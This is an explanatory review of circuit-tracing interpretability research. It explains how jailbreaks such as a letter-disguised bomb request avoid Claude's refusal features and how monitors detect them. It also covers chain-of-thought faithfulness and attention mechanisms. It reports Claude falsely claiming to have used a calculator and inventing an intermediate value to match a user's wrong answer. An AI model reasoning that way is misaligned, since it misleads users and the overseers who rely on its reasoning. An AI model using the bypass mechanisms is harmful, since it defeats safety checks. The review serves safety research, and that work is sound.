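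The model began its refusal at the start of the next sentence, with the word "However". In the graph, harmful-request and new-sentence features together promote this word. Another group of refusal features opposes it and promotes a direct refusal beginning with "I".

Lindsey and colleagues set the new-sentence features to zero in two experiments. With attention fixed, the probability of "However" fell from 59% to 7% and that of "I" rose to 81%, so the model still refused, but more directly. When they let attention change, the model gave a 98% probability to a word that continued the instructions. The features therefore help determine whether the model refuses, as well as how it words the refusal. They influence whether it refuses through changes in attention, which the first experiment prevented and the graph doesn't include.

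In Gemma-2, an open model, how active refusal features are also depends on the position in the text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) followed several transcoder features linked to refusal as the model processed a harmful reply. They were almost inactive throughout the reply, but became strongly active when the researchers inserted the marker that opens a new model turn, and the model then refused. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues often saw harmful-request features active on the line breaks between a user's request and Claude's reply. Models may gather evidence for a refusal at some tokens that carry little meaning themselves.

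### Why the refusal features stayed quiet

A graph normally includes only active features, so it can show what made Claude continue but not what kept a refusal feature inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found the missing "make a bomb" features by comparing the jailbreak with the direct request. Without a similar prompt that Claude refused, it would have been much harder to know which of the 30 million features to look for.

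Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found evidence of redundant refusal features that stay inactive unless someone suppresses earlier ones. An ordinary graph would omit these inactive features, so a researcher who suppressed the visible refusal features and still got a refusal might mistakenly conclude that the graph had identified the wrong mechanism.

### Refusals that led back to errors

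The main gaps in the jailbreak analysis were in attention and inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace Claude's refusal of a scrambled request back to the prompt because of reconstruction errors.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of short research notes that the company asks readers to treat as preliminary, describes a less extreme case of the same thing. Another failed attack spelled out "bomb" as separate letters. The model put the letters together and refused, but the researchers found no features in the graph specific to making a bomb. Features for the word "bomb" led almost directly to the harmful-request features.

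This seemed to conflict with the explanation of the successful jailbreak, in which the mention of a bomb alone was not enough to cause a refusal. If the word "make" had little influence, the model should also refuse harmless questions about bombs. The researchers tested this prediction by asking how to *detect* a bomb. The model still refused, and described the request as one about creating explosives. When they disguised the same question with initials, as in the successful jailbreak, the model answered it.

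The researchers had therefore used the graph to find an unexpected mistaken refusal, which they confirmed by asking the model more questions. But the graph didn't explain the mistake. One bomb feature seemed to promote the refusal, but it was more active on an ordinary question about detecting bombs, which Claude answered. Tracing back from the other harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes. The researchers speculate that the separated letters resembled jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would support this.

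Feature labels were another source of confusion. The published example texts for one feature in the "bomb" group suggested that it represented making bombs. When the researchers wrote more varied prompts, the feature was more active on a question about what "bomb" means in slang (113.5% of the highest value in the published examples) than on a direct question about how to make one (89.3%). A researcher relying on the published examples could have concluded that the "make a bomb" features were present after all.

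### Jailbreaks in open models

Several groups have since looked for signs of jailbreaks inside open models. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, paired 30 attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat with harmless prompts and compared the graphs. They counted features that became weaker, features that newly appeared and the overall difference between the graphs. They also measured how much the 20 strongest paths in the harmless graph changed. If $A$ is a path's strength in that graph and $A'$ its strength under attack, the change is

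$$R = \frac{|A' - A|}{A}.$$

A path that fell from 0.4 to 0.1 would score 0.75. The average of these scores was the only one of the four measures that correlated significantly with an attack's success, at 0.46. Wagle and colleagues conclude that in successful jailbreaks the computation bypasses the model's safety features without switching them off.

The evidence for this is thin, because only four attacks succeeded. The p-value was 0.010, and a standard correction for testing four measures raises it to 0.04, just under the usual threshold. Among 11 attacks that moved from a harmless subject to a harmful one, the path measure perfectly separated the four successes from the seven failures, but the researchers chose the dividing line after seeing the results. The graphs also covered only early layers, so they may have missed the part of the model that determines whether it refuses.

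Wagle and colleagues then removed the three strongest new features in each successful attack. This didn't restore refusal in any of the four cases, even though the paper's abstract says that such interventions improve robustness. They suggest that the attacks act through many features at once. The researchers may also have removed the wrong features, because they chose them by activity. *CRaFT* (2026) reports that a feature's influence in a cross-layer transcoder's graph is a better guide than its activity to whether it controls refusal.

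The path measure also failed as a general detector. In another 500 pairs, the harmless prompt and the attack were about unrelated subjects. Although 42 of the attacks succeeded, the measure was zero for every pair because the two graphs had no paths in common. A detector based on this measure would therefore need a closely matched harmless prompt for each suspicious one, and such prompts are rarely available in practice.

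*JailbreakScope*, a broader study, suggests a different mechanism. It tested seven kinds of jailbreak on five models and examined the components that matter for safe answers. The attacks generally strengthened components that promoted agreement and weakened those that produced a refusal. Wagle and colleagues found no link between weakened features and a jailbreak's success, but with only four successes they could easily have missed a link. Different attacks may also work in different ways.

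Knowing where refusal develops could help with detection. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) used causal tracing on three harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B and found that the refusal signal built up at only a few token positions, in the intermediate layers. Averaging the model's activity over a whole prompt can therefore hide the signal.

The security firm Zenity looked for features that a monitor could watch. Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* reports that features related to cyberattacks and illegal activity were active in Gemma-2-2B even while it complied with a harmful request. Strengthening a group of "regret" features in Qwen3-4B turned a partial refusal into an outright one. But some graphs had no clear path from the prompt to the features that determined the reply. The *Appendix* to that work gives replacement scores of only 0.28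 to 0.35 for a smaller Qwen model, which means errors accounted for about two-thirds or more of the influence on the output.

A monitor can work without a complete path from the prompt to the reply, but it must avoid too many false alarms. Zenity has not yet measured how often these features are active in legitimate conversations about security. Claude's bomb features were active on a harmless question about detecting bombs, so a monitor that checked only for dangerous subjects would probably flag many innocent users.

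## Reasoning written out over many tokens

Lindsey and colleagues had to build graphs at several words to explain one short reply to a jailbreak. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may produce thousands of words. At one graph per token and one to two hours to read each graph, a complete account of a 7,000-token chain of thought would take 3.5 to 7 years of full-time work. When Anthropic introduced the method, it acknowledged that chains this long would require better tracing and better ways for people to make sense of the results.

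### Which tokens to trace, and how to join the graphs

Tracing fewer tokens would save work. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) argues for treating the sentence as the unit of analysis. According to a post about the paper, a chain usually has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. One graph per sentence would still require about 230 to 700 graphs for a 7,000-token chain, and the researcher would have to choose which token in each sentence to trace.

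Researchers also have to join the graphs. A graph for a late token treats all the earlier text as input, whether the user or the model wrote it. Suppose a model writes "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is" and then "Austin". The graph for "Austin" may lead back only as far as the word "Texas". To find out why the model wrote "Texas", researchers need a second graph for that word.

The two graphs meet at "Texas", but edge strengths don't carry over from one to the other. The earlier graph explains the logit for "Texas". The later one starts from the word itself, after the model has picked it from several candidates, and is the same whether "Texas" had a probability of 60% or 99%. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) joins graphs by keeping every dependency that appears in any of them, but records only that a dependency exists, not how strong it is.

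*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in a simpler method, which assigns credit to input tokens rather than features. The model's own intermediate text receives most of the credit, so little of it reaches the original prompt. A researcher who traces only the final answer could therefore conclude that it came from the written reasoning, without learning where that reasoning came from.

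### A calculation, a guess and a calculation in reverse

Lindsey and colleagues dealt with the problem of scale by tracing the point where a written calculation gives its result. They compared three maths answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out whether the chain of thought was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model actually reached the result.

In one example, Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied, so this step was faithful.

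In another, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without caring whether it is true. They couldn't rule out a computation the graph had missed. The guess might also have been informed, since the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

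In the last example, Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 activated features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted the digit 8. The model had worked backwards to find a value that would lead to the user's answer. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so the invented number looks plausible. If the researchers had traced only the final 4, the graph might have led back to the written 0.8 and 5 and looked like ordinary multiplication.

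The researchers then suppressed each group of features in this circuit. Suppressing the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features moved the model's response away from 0.8, and suppressing the features for the result of the division or for saying "8" made an answer beginning with 8 less likely. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, Claude's chain of thought on the cosine problem consistently ended at whatever number the user gave. On the square root problem, Claude sometimes second-guessed itself but always ended with the correct answer.

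Anyone can run the second test without access to the model's internal activity, and its result is already good evidence that the suggestion determined the answer. The graph also helps explain how the model got from the suggestion to the false intermediate value. It doesn't explain why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on attention.

Lindsey and colleagues also note that the prompts were somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor reading an ordinary chain of thought might not know which step to suspect. Three examples can't show how often models invent calculations. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used other methods to estimate when nine models had internally settled on an answer and when their written reasoning arrived at one. The two estimates agreed on only 61.9% of steps. But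 a model that settles on an answer early may still describe its reasons accurately, so this figure is not a rate of invented calculations.

### Scoring a chain automatically

Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts, which a program could then detect. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) took an early step in this direction with a method they call CRV, though it detects mistakes rather than unfaithful reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, they built one graph for each reasoning step of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They reduced each graph to statistics, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to predict from these whether the step was wrong.

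On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, CRV scored 92.5 for arithmetic, 75.9 for true-or-false logic and 70.2 for school maths problems. The best alternatives scored 76.5, 58.8 and 62.6. But to catch 95% of the wrong steps in the school problems, CRV would also have flagged about 80% of the correct ones. The signs of error differed greatly between types of task. Zhao and colleagues think the method needs too much computation for practical use, and they avoided models that write long chains with searching and backtracking.

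A correct step can still be unfaithful, so finding mistakes isn't enough. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect unfaithfulness by comparing graphs with the written reasoning. Their method, CIE-Scorer, first selects a few tokens in each sentence. It discards those the model was nearly certain to write. It then replaces each remaining token, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. A token's importance is

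$$I = N(1 + \beta H),$$

where $N$ is the size of this change and $H$ is the model's uncertainty about the token, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, uncertainty can raise a token's score by at most half.

The software builds one graph per sentence, tracing back from the last selected token and including only features on the selected tokens. A neural network compresses each graph into a vector. A second vector represents the written sentence, though it comes from the model's average internal activity on that sentence and not from the words alone. The software links the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of vector, and finds the matching between them that minimizes a combined measure of how much the matched sentences differ and how differently they connect to other sentences. If the resulting distance $s$ is above a threshold, the software labels the whole chain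 unfaithful, without identifying which step is at fault.

The distance is not a direct measurement of a mismatch, because the researchers train the system on chains that people have labelled. For each chain, training minimises

$$(1-y)\,s + y\max(0,\, m-s),$$

where $y$ is 1 for an unfaithful chain and 0 for a faithful one. This pulls the two networks together for faithful chains and pushes them at least $m$ apart for unfaithful ones.

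Shen and colleagues compared CIE-Scorer with 11 other methods on chains from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For three of the methods, the table gives the percentage of chains each classified correctly.

| Type of question | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | out of memory | 52.9 |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0 | 68.0 | 61.1 |
| Algebra | 77.0 | 63.0 | 73.7 |
| Biomedicine | 78.0 | out of memory | 70.2 |

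A second table in the paper swaps the algebra and biomedicine scores, but they differ by only a point. CIE-Scorer had the highest accuracy on every dataset. Its lead over the best alternative was smaller on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, at 1.4 to 4.2 points. Selecting tokens cut peak memory use by about half compared with CRV. Detectors mostly transferred poorly between algebra and the other subjects, in either direction.

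Some of the lead may come from training on the labels, which most of the other methods don't do. A more basic limitation is that people assigned the labels using visible signs, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance. The invented cosine looked like an ordinary calculation, so such a benchmark can't show whether CIE-Scorer would catch it. Because the method makes errors on 22–31% of chains, a low score would not establish that a chain is faithful, but the scores could help people choose which chains to examine.

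### Tracing only what reasoning training changed

Reasoning models are language models trained further to write long chains of thought. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, reduced the amount to trace by modelling only what this training changed. They compared two reasoning models with the models they were made from: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B.

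Unlike an ordinary transcoder, a transcoder adapter runs beside the original model's MLP layer and supplies what the reasoning model's version would add or remove:

$$\hat{h}_\ell = \hat{h}'_\ell + \text{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(\hat{h}'_\ell) + T_\ell(\hat{h}'_\ell).$$

Here $\hat{h}'_\ell$ is the residual stream after attention and $T_\ell$ is the adapter. Attention and all other parts come from the reasoning model. Because the adapter learns only a difference, it needs an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders.

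On text written by the 7B reasoning model, the original model and the reasoning model disagreed about the most likely next token 39.2% of the time. Using the reasoning model's attention and other non-MLP parts lowered this to 28.5%, and adding an adapter lowered it to between 13.6% and 9.2%. The adapters removed between half and two-thirds of the disagreement that came from the MLP layers. Retraining those layers directly on the same data lowered the disagreement only to 8.5%, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from the data, which a different reasoning model had written.

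Hu and colleagues used an adapter with 1.4 active features per token for their main analysis. With it, the 7B model could write thousands of mostly coherent tokens. It got stuck repeating itself in 8.3% of responses, compared with 0.2% for the real reasoning model. A language model sorted the adapter's features by their example texts. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% concerned maths, science or code, and only 9% related to habits typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or correcting oneself. Removing this last group shortened the average response from 7,216 tokens to about 2,800 but lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. Removing the language features lowered accuracy by almost as much, 2.7 points, but shortened responses by only half as much.

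The researchers then traced why the model writes "Wait". In one competition problem, after about 1,100 tokens, the model had correctly concluded that the answer was 70, yet its most likely next word was "Wait". The main contributors in the graph were features that promote words of hesitation. These received input from features active on the formatting at the start of the conversation, and from the original model's processing. The "70" did not contribute meaningfully, and no adapter feature seemed to check the answer or represent doubt about it.

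To test this beyond one token, Hu and colleagues identified all 5,623 features of these two kinds, about 2.5% of the total, and removed them while the model wrote complete answers. The word "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens. Some of this drop was expected, because the researchers had selected most of the features for promoting such words. The changes in length and accuracy are more informative. Responses shortened by more than half, while accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest. Removing as many as 50,000 random features had a smaller effect on hesitation and length. Partly cancelling the hesitation features in the real reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy.

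This model's "Wait" is poor evidence that it has found a reason to doubt its answer. However, the original model's MLP layers may already do some checking that the adapter doesn't break down into features, and changes to attention are also unexplained. The model is small and learned to reason by imitating a larger one, so larger reasoning models may write "Wait" for other reasons.

Hu and colleagues used a few graphs to form a hypothesis and then tested it on whole responses, so they didn't have to join graphs for thousands of tokens. This works for a behavior that recurs throughout a chain of thought. But an invented value like the 0.8 may appear only once, and a researcher still has to know which token to trace to find it.

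## What the graphs leave out: attention, inactive features and other prompts

When Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, the graph traced that value back to the user's suggested answer of 4, but it didn't show why attention had carried the 4 into the calculation. Part of the jailbreak also went unexplained because the graph didn't show why attention moved information where it did. These gaps result from how the graphs are designed, so a more accurate transcoder would not fix them.

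### What moved, but not why

An attention head first scores the earlier positions, then copies information mostly from those with high scores. Circuit tracing freezes the attention weights, so its graphs show the copying but not how the scores were computed.

On some prompts, attention scoring is most of what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph had direct edges from "Sally" features, active on the name in the prompt, to "Sally" in the output. It shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier, which is already obvious from the prompt, but it doesn't explain why the model copied that word and not another.

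Earlier research on very small models suggested an answer, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. From the second "Aunt", it would attend to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

The graph for the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II has a similar gap. Investigating further, the researchers found three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option, and interventions showed that they were crucial. The researchers guessed that the final position attends to whichever option has these features. They couldn't test this with the graph, because the features would affect the answer by directing attention, which the graph holds fixed.

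### Splitting an attention score into pairs

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to explain the scores. Let $\mathbf{x}_q$ be the residual stream at the position that draws information, called the query, and $\mathbf{x}_k$ the stream at a position that may supply it, called the key. Leaving aside scaling and the adjustments that many models make for word position, a head's score for the two is

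$$s_{qk} = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k,$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. The researchers write each stream as a sum of features, plus a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a_j\; \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{v}_j + (\text{terms that include a bias or an error}).$$

Here $i$ indexes the features at the query and $j$ indexes those at the key, $a$ is a feature's activity, and $\mathbf{v}$ is its vector. Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features. If a query feature has an activity of 2, a key feature has an activity of 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

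A score matters only if the head then carries something that affects the answer. For an edge between a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, head $h$ contributes

$$\alpha_h\; \mathbf{v}_t^{\top} M_h\, \mathbf{v}_s\; a_s\, a_t,$$

where $M_h$ is the matrix the head applies to what it copies and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight between the two positions. The researcher finds the heads that contribute most to an important edge and then examines the feature pairs behind their scores.

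This adds much computation and reading. With 200 active features at each position, one attention score involves 40,000 feature pairs, and every head has a score for every pair of positions. Assigning an edge to particular heads is also difficult when the two features are several layers apart, because information can pass through one head after another. With ten heads per layer, information can go through any one of them or bypass them all, so there are $11^5$, or about 161,000, possible routes across five layers.

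Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so no edge involves a chain of heads. But this makes edges through MLP layers nonlinear, and they may hold only for the prompt being studied, so the method loses the main advantage of transcoders. They had tried two alternatives, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

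### What the pairs revealed

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" favoured names, especially those of aunts or uncles. "Sally" was marked as an aunt's name because other heads had already copied "Aunt" onto it. Those other heads matched features for a first name with features for a title that comes before a name.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only when calculating attention scores and only in the most relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. The intervention didn't change what the heads could copy, so this is good evidence that the features affected where the heads attended. The researchers had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze attention in the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise compensate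 for the ones that stop attending.

For the World War II question, the pairs supported the earlier guess. The relevant heads generally attended to correct answers on any prompt, and did so more strongly when other features indicated that the model had to answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. But when the researchers tried to find out how the model had identified 1945 as correct, error nodes hid the inputs from other words.

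The method also uncovered a mechanism the researchers hadn't expected. They asked Claude whether a banana is yellow or, in another version, red. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. These two sets of heads then wrote features that led towards "Yes" and "No" respectively. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with the colour in the question, as one might expect. On the "yellow" prompt, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the heads' query input was enough to change the answer to "No".

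The features on "banana" were mostly similar in the two versions, so an ordinary graph would have shown little about why the answers differed. The same heads also helped distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The model again seemed to check whether the equation was correct without first calculating the sum. The researchers have not yet established what other kinds of statement these heads can check.

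A position's score still doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets, because the model converts a head's scores into weights that add up to 1. A position with a score of 5 gets about 98% of the attention if the only other position has a score of 1, but only half if the other position also has a score of 5. To explain why a head attended to one word, a researcher may therefore need to know what lowered the scores of the others. The method provides those scores too, but so far someone has to look through them by hand.

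### Harmful intent and wrong answers

In November 2025, a team at Anthropic used the method to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before the question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

Guessing between two options would be right about 50% of the time, so the model could have been withholding the right answer on about half the questions or choosing almost arbitrarily. The researchers checked whether it still represented which answer was true. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature remained more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. They also examined the attention heads that normally select the correct option. Under harmful intent, these heads gave the two options similar attention, often slightly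 more to the wrong one. The problem therefore arose in attention, before any later layer could have reversed a correct choice.

One feature stood out at the query. The researchers called it "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary text, it is active when a model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing it restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the query input of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is strong evidence that it acts through attention.

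The "refuse and redirect" feature lowered the attention scores of positions with harm-detection features but had no significant interaction with the "correct answer" features. The interaction with harm-detection features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. If it explains the wrong answers, the harm features should reduce attention to the correct option more than to the wrong one. Making the wrong option appear more harmful restored accuracy to 81%, but suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't reliably help. The researchers suggest that many features may contribute to detecting harm, and also found that error terms interacted with the refusal feature. The role of "refuse and redirect" is therefore much better established than the source of the harm signal.

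Before conversation training, the model answered every question correctly, even with the harmful statement. Training after that point must have caused the change in behaviour, but it may have used a mechanism that already existed.

### Why heads remain hard to read

An attention head may do different things on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced an interactive tool for examining one head across many passages. They found that a head previously studied for helping Claude keep track of line length has three unrelated functions. It connects line breaks, the tokens of a long word, and the two tokens of a year such as 1776.

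The feature pairs for individual years correctly described the examples and suggested that the head works for any year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

The head that selects multiple-choice answers had the opposite problem. None of the passages that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. It seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as a correct option, the label for a film review's sentiment or the next speaker in a dialogue. Each case involves different features, but Luger and colleagues think this may be a single general function, though they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

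Sometimes the words don't explain why a head attends to a particular token. In a passage about Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The feature pairs showed that an earlier head had written Zambian features onto "a". Further tests suggested that the head attending from "Ivory" often connects a place with something that doesn't belong to it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered its attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

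Ideally, researchers would replace attention layers with simpler units, as they already replace MLP layers with transcoders. Luger and colleagues explain that this is harder because a neuron always writes the same vector, whereas a head can copy many different ones. Most existing replacements use units that each write in a single direction, so a head that can copy any word becomes many separate units. Some functions may also involve several heads at once, although no one has confirmed an example in a real language model.

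*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) describes Anthropic's earlier attempts at such a replacement. Kamath and colleagues later set aside one of these, the multi-token transcoder, among other alternatives. The research group OpenMOSS has built a more complete replacement for Qwen3-1.7B, and Neuronpedia can now draw graphs from it. These graphs have separate nodes for attention units, and a user can see which pairs of features caused each unit to attend where it did.

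*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes a set of transcoders that replace every attention and MLP layer of GPT-2. Separate transcoders learn features for the queries and the keys. About 10 to 20 of each are active per token, so an attention score involves only about 100 to 400 pairs of features, few enough to examine. Later layers need more features than early ones to reproduce the attention patterns, and Luger and colleagues likewise found heads in the middle layers harder to read than early ones. These transcoders reconstruct scores, so a researcher still has to account for competition between positions.

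Another option is to change the model so that its attention is simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to use fewer attention connections. Explaining 90% of the attention effects in its graphs then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. But those graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may have reached its answers differently.

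### Features that stay off

The jailbreak succeeded partly because certain features stayed inactive, and graphs omit inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues found another example in how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default, but features for familiar names suppress it. This suppression lets the model answer when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. If the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model replies that it doesn't know.

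An ordinary graph of the answer about Jordan can show what promoted "basketball", but not that the model would normally have declined to answer. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 4 from its default inputs and −6 from features for a known name. The total of −2 is below its threshold, so the feature is inactive and has no node in the graph. This omission matters especially for false answers, because to explain why a model made something up, researchers need to know what switched off the features that should have stopped it.

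If researchers already suspect an inactive feature, they can add it to the graph and calculate its inputs. As with the jailbreak, it is hard to know which one to add. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compare pairs of prompts, such as one about Jordan and one about Batkin, and keep the features that are active on at least one of them. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, suppressing the "can't answer" features on the Batkin question made the model claim quite consistently that he plays chess. These features had been preventing a false answer, so their absence from a graph can matter as much as the features it includes.

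To make the comparison, researchers have to guess which change to the prompt will matter, so they lose some of the benefit of a method that doesn't need a hypothesis in advance. Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off each active feature in turn and looking for inactive features that become active. This might reveal some of the redundant refusal features that Prakash and colleagues describe, but it would miss a feature if two others were each strong enough to keep it off on their own.

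### From one prompt to a general rule

Tracing many prompts is slow, so researchers would like to read general rules directly from the connections between features. Within a token position, part of each connection is the same on every prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, this "virtual weight" is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\Big)^{\top} \mathbf{g}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that the source feature writes at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the target's encoder. Effects that pass through attention aren't included, because they change with the attention pattern.

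A model may never use a connection that has a large virtual weight. Feature vectors overlap in the residual stream, so almost every feature has some connection to every later one, and two features may be strongly connected even if they are never active together. Such a connection is a form of interference and has no effect when the model processes ordinary text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many had no clear relation to games.

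They corrected for this by taking into account how often features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

The fraction is the source's average activity, weighted toward tokens where the target is strongly active. If the source is never active when the target is, even a virtual weight of 5 becomes zero. If the average is 4, a virtual weight of 0.5 becomes 2. After this correction, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense.

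But some extremely small virtual weights now ranked near the top because their features were often active together. So the correction removes interference, but it can also make a weak connection look important. It also handles suppression badly. If a feature for a known name always switched off a "can't answer" feature, the two would never be active together, and the correction would delete the connection that kept the second one off.

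The most successful general circuits have come from studying a narrow subject. In work on addition, for example, researchers compared only features that were active on sums. This avoids many irrelevant connections, but it works best when researchers can list the relevant inputs.

### Interference in a one-layer model

The evidence for interference in real language models was indirect until August 2026, when Turner, Wu and Batson measured it in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They replaced the model's MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated all of the roughly 331 million connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs.

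For example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection changes the model's predictions, it makes them worse. A badly trained transcoder can't have caused this connection, because the tokens and outputs it links are the model's own.

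The researchers measured a connection's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities on average, and its helpfulness, which is how much worse the model predicts the training text without it. The "utions" connection was harmful, but about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", because other parts of the model outweighed it. Ranking the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place.

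The size of a connection was an unreliable guide to its importance. The largest connections of a feature active on Chinese text promoted parts of Chinese characters and were helpful, but those of a feature active on the endings of French words promoted Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful. Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective connections in the whole model were all helpful, but connections of middling effectiveness included both helpful and harmful ones.

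Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the model's prediction loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.33 at the end of training. But the remaining 30% still amounts to about 99 million connections, over 30 times the number of parameters in the model.

Measuring helpfulness directly didn't solve this. In a random sample, 47.6% of connections improved prediction on average, though many of these effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% account for 90% of the total benefit. That would still be about 8 million connections for a single layer, and finding them would require measuring each connection, which takes a lot of compute. They conclude that a better filter is unlikely to make the model readable, and that researchers need different units that require fewer connections, such as ones that group tokens by language or part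 of speech.

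## How much of the model's behaviour the graphs explain

No single number measures how much of a model's behaviour circuit tracing explains. The two papers that introduced the method contain several numbers that look like coverage rates, but each measures something different.

| Figure | What it counts | Model | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% | Prompts whose graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Those the researchers chose to try |
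| 50% | Next tokens on which the replacement model agrees with the original | 18-layer research model | Random text, filtered |
| 0.61 and 0.80 | Replacement and completeness scores | 18-layer research model | One |
| Not measured | Share of the computation that a published diagram covers | Both | Published cases |

### A quarter of the prompts tried

The 25% is a rough estimate by Lindsey and colleagues, who say the rate is difficult to quantify. It depends on their judgement of what counted as satisfying and on the prompts they chose. The rate for ordinary text could be higher or lower, because researchers tend to pick more interesting behaviours than the average sentence involves, but also have reason to avoid prompts on which they expect the method to fail.

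The 25% is the share of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues learned something, even if they didn't fully explain the model's behaviour. They say that even in these successful cases, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The case studies are all successes. Lindsey and colleagues call them existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The Dallas graph and its interventions can establish that Claude sometimes recalls a state as a step towards naming its capital. Such cases can't show how often Claude reasons in steps, because the method may reveal this kind of reasoning more easily than others. Behaviours that depend mainly on attention are probably under-represented, since Ameisen and colleagues found that in many cases the missing attention step made their graphs "essentially useless".

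### Half of the next tokens

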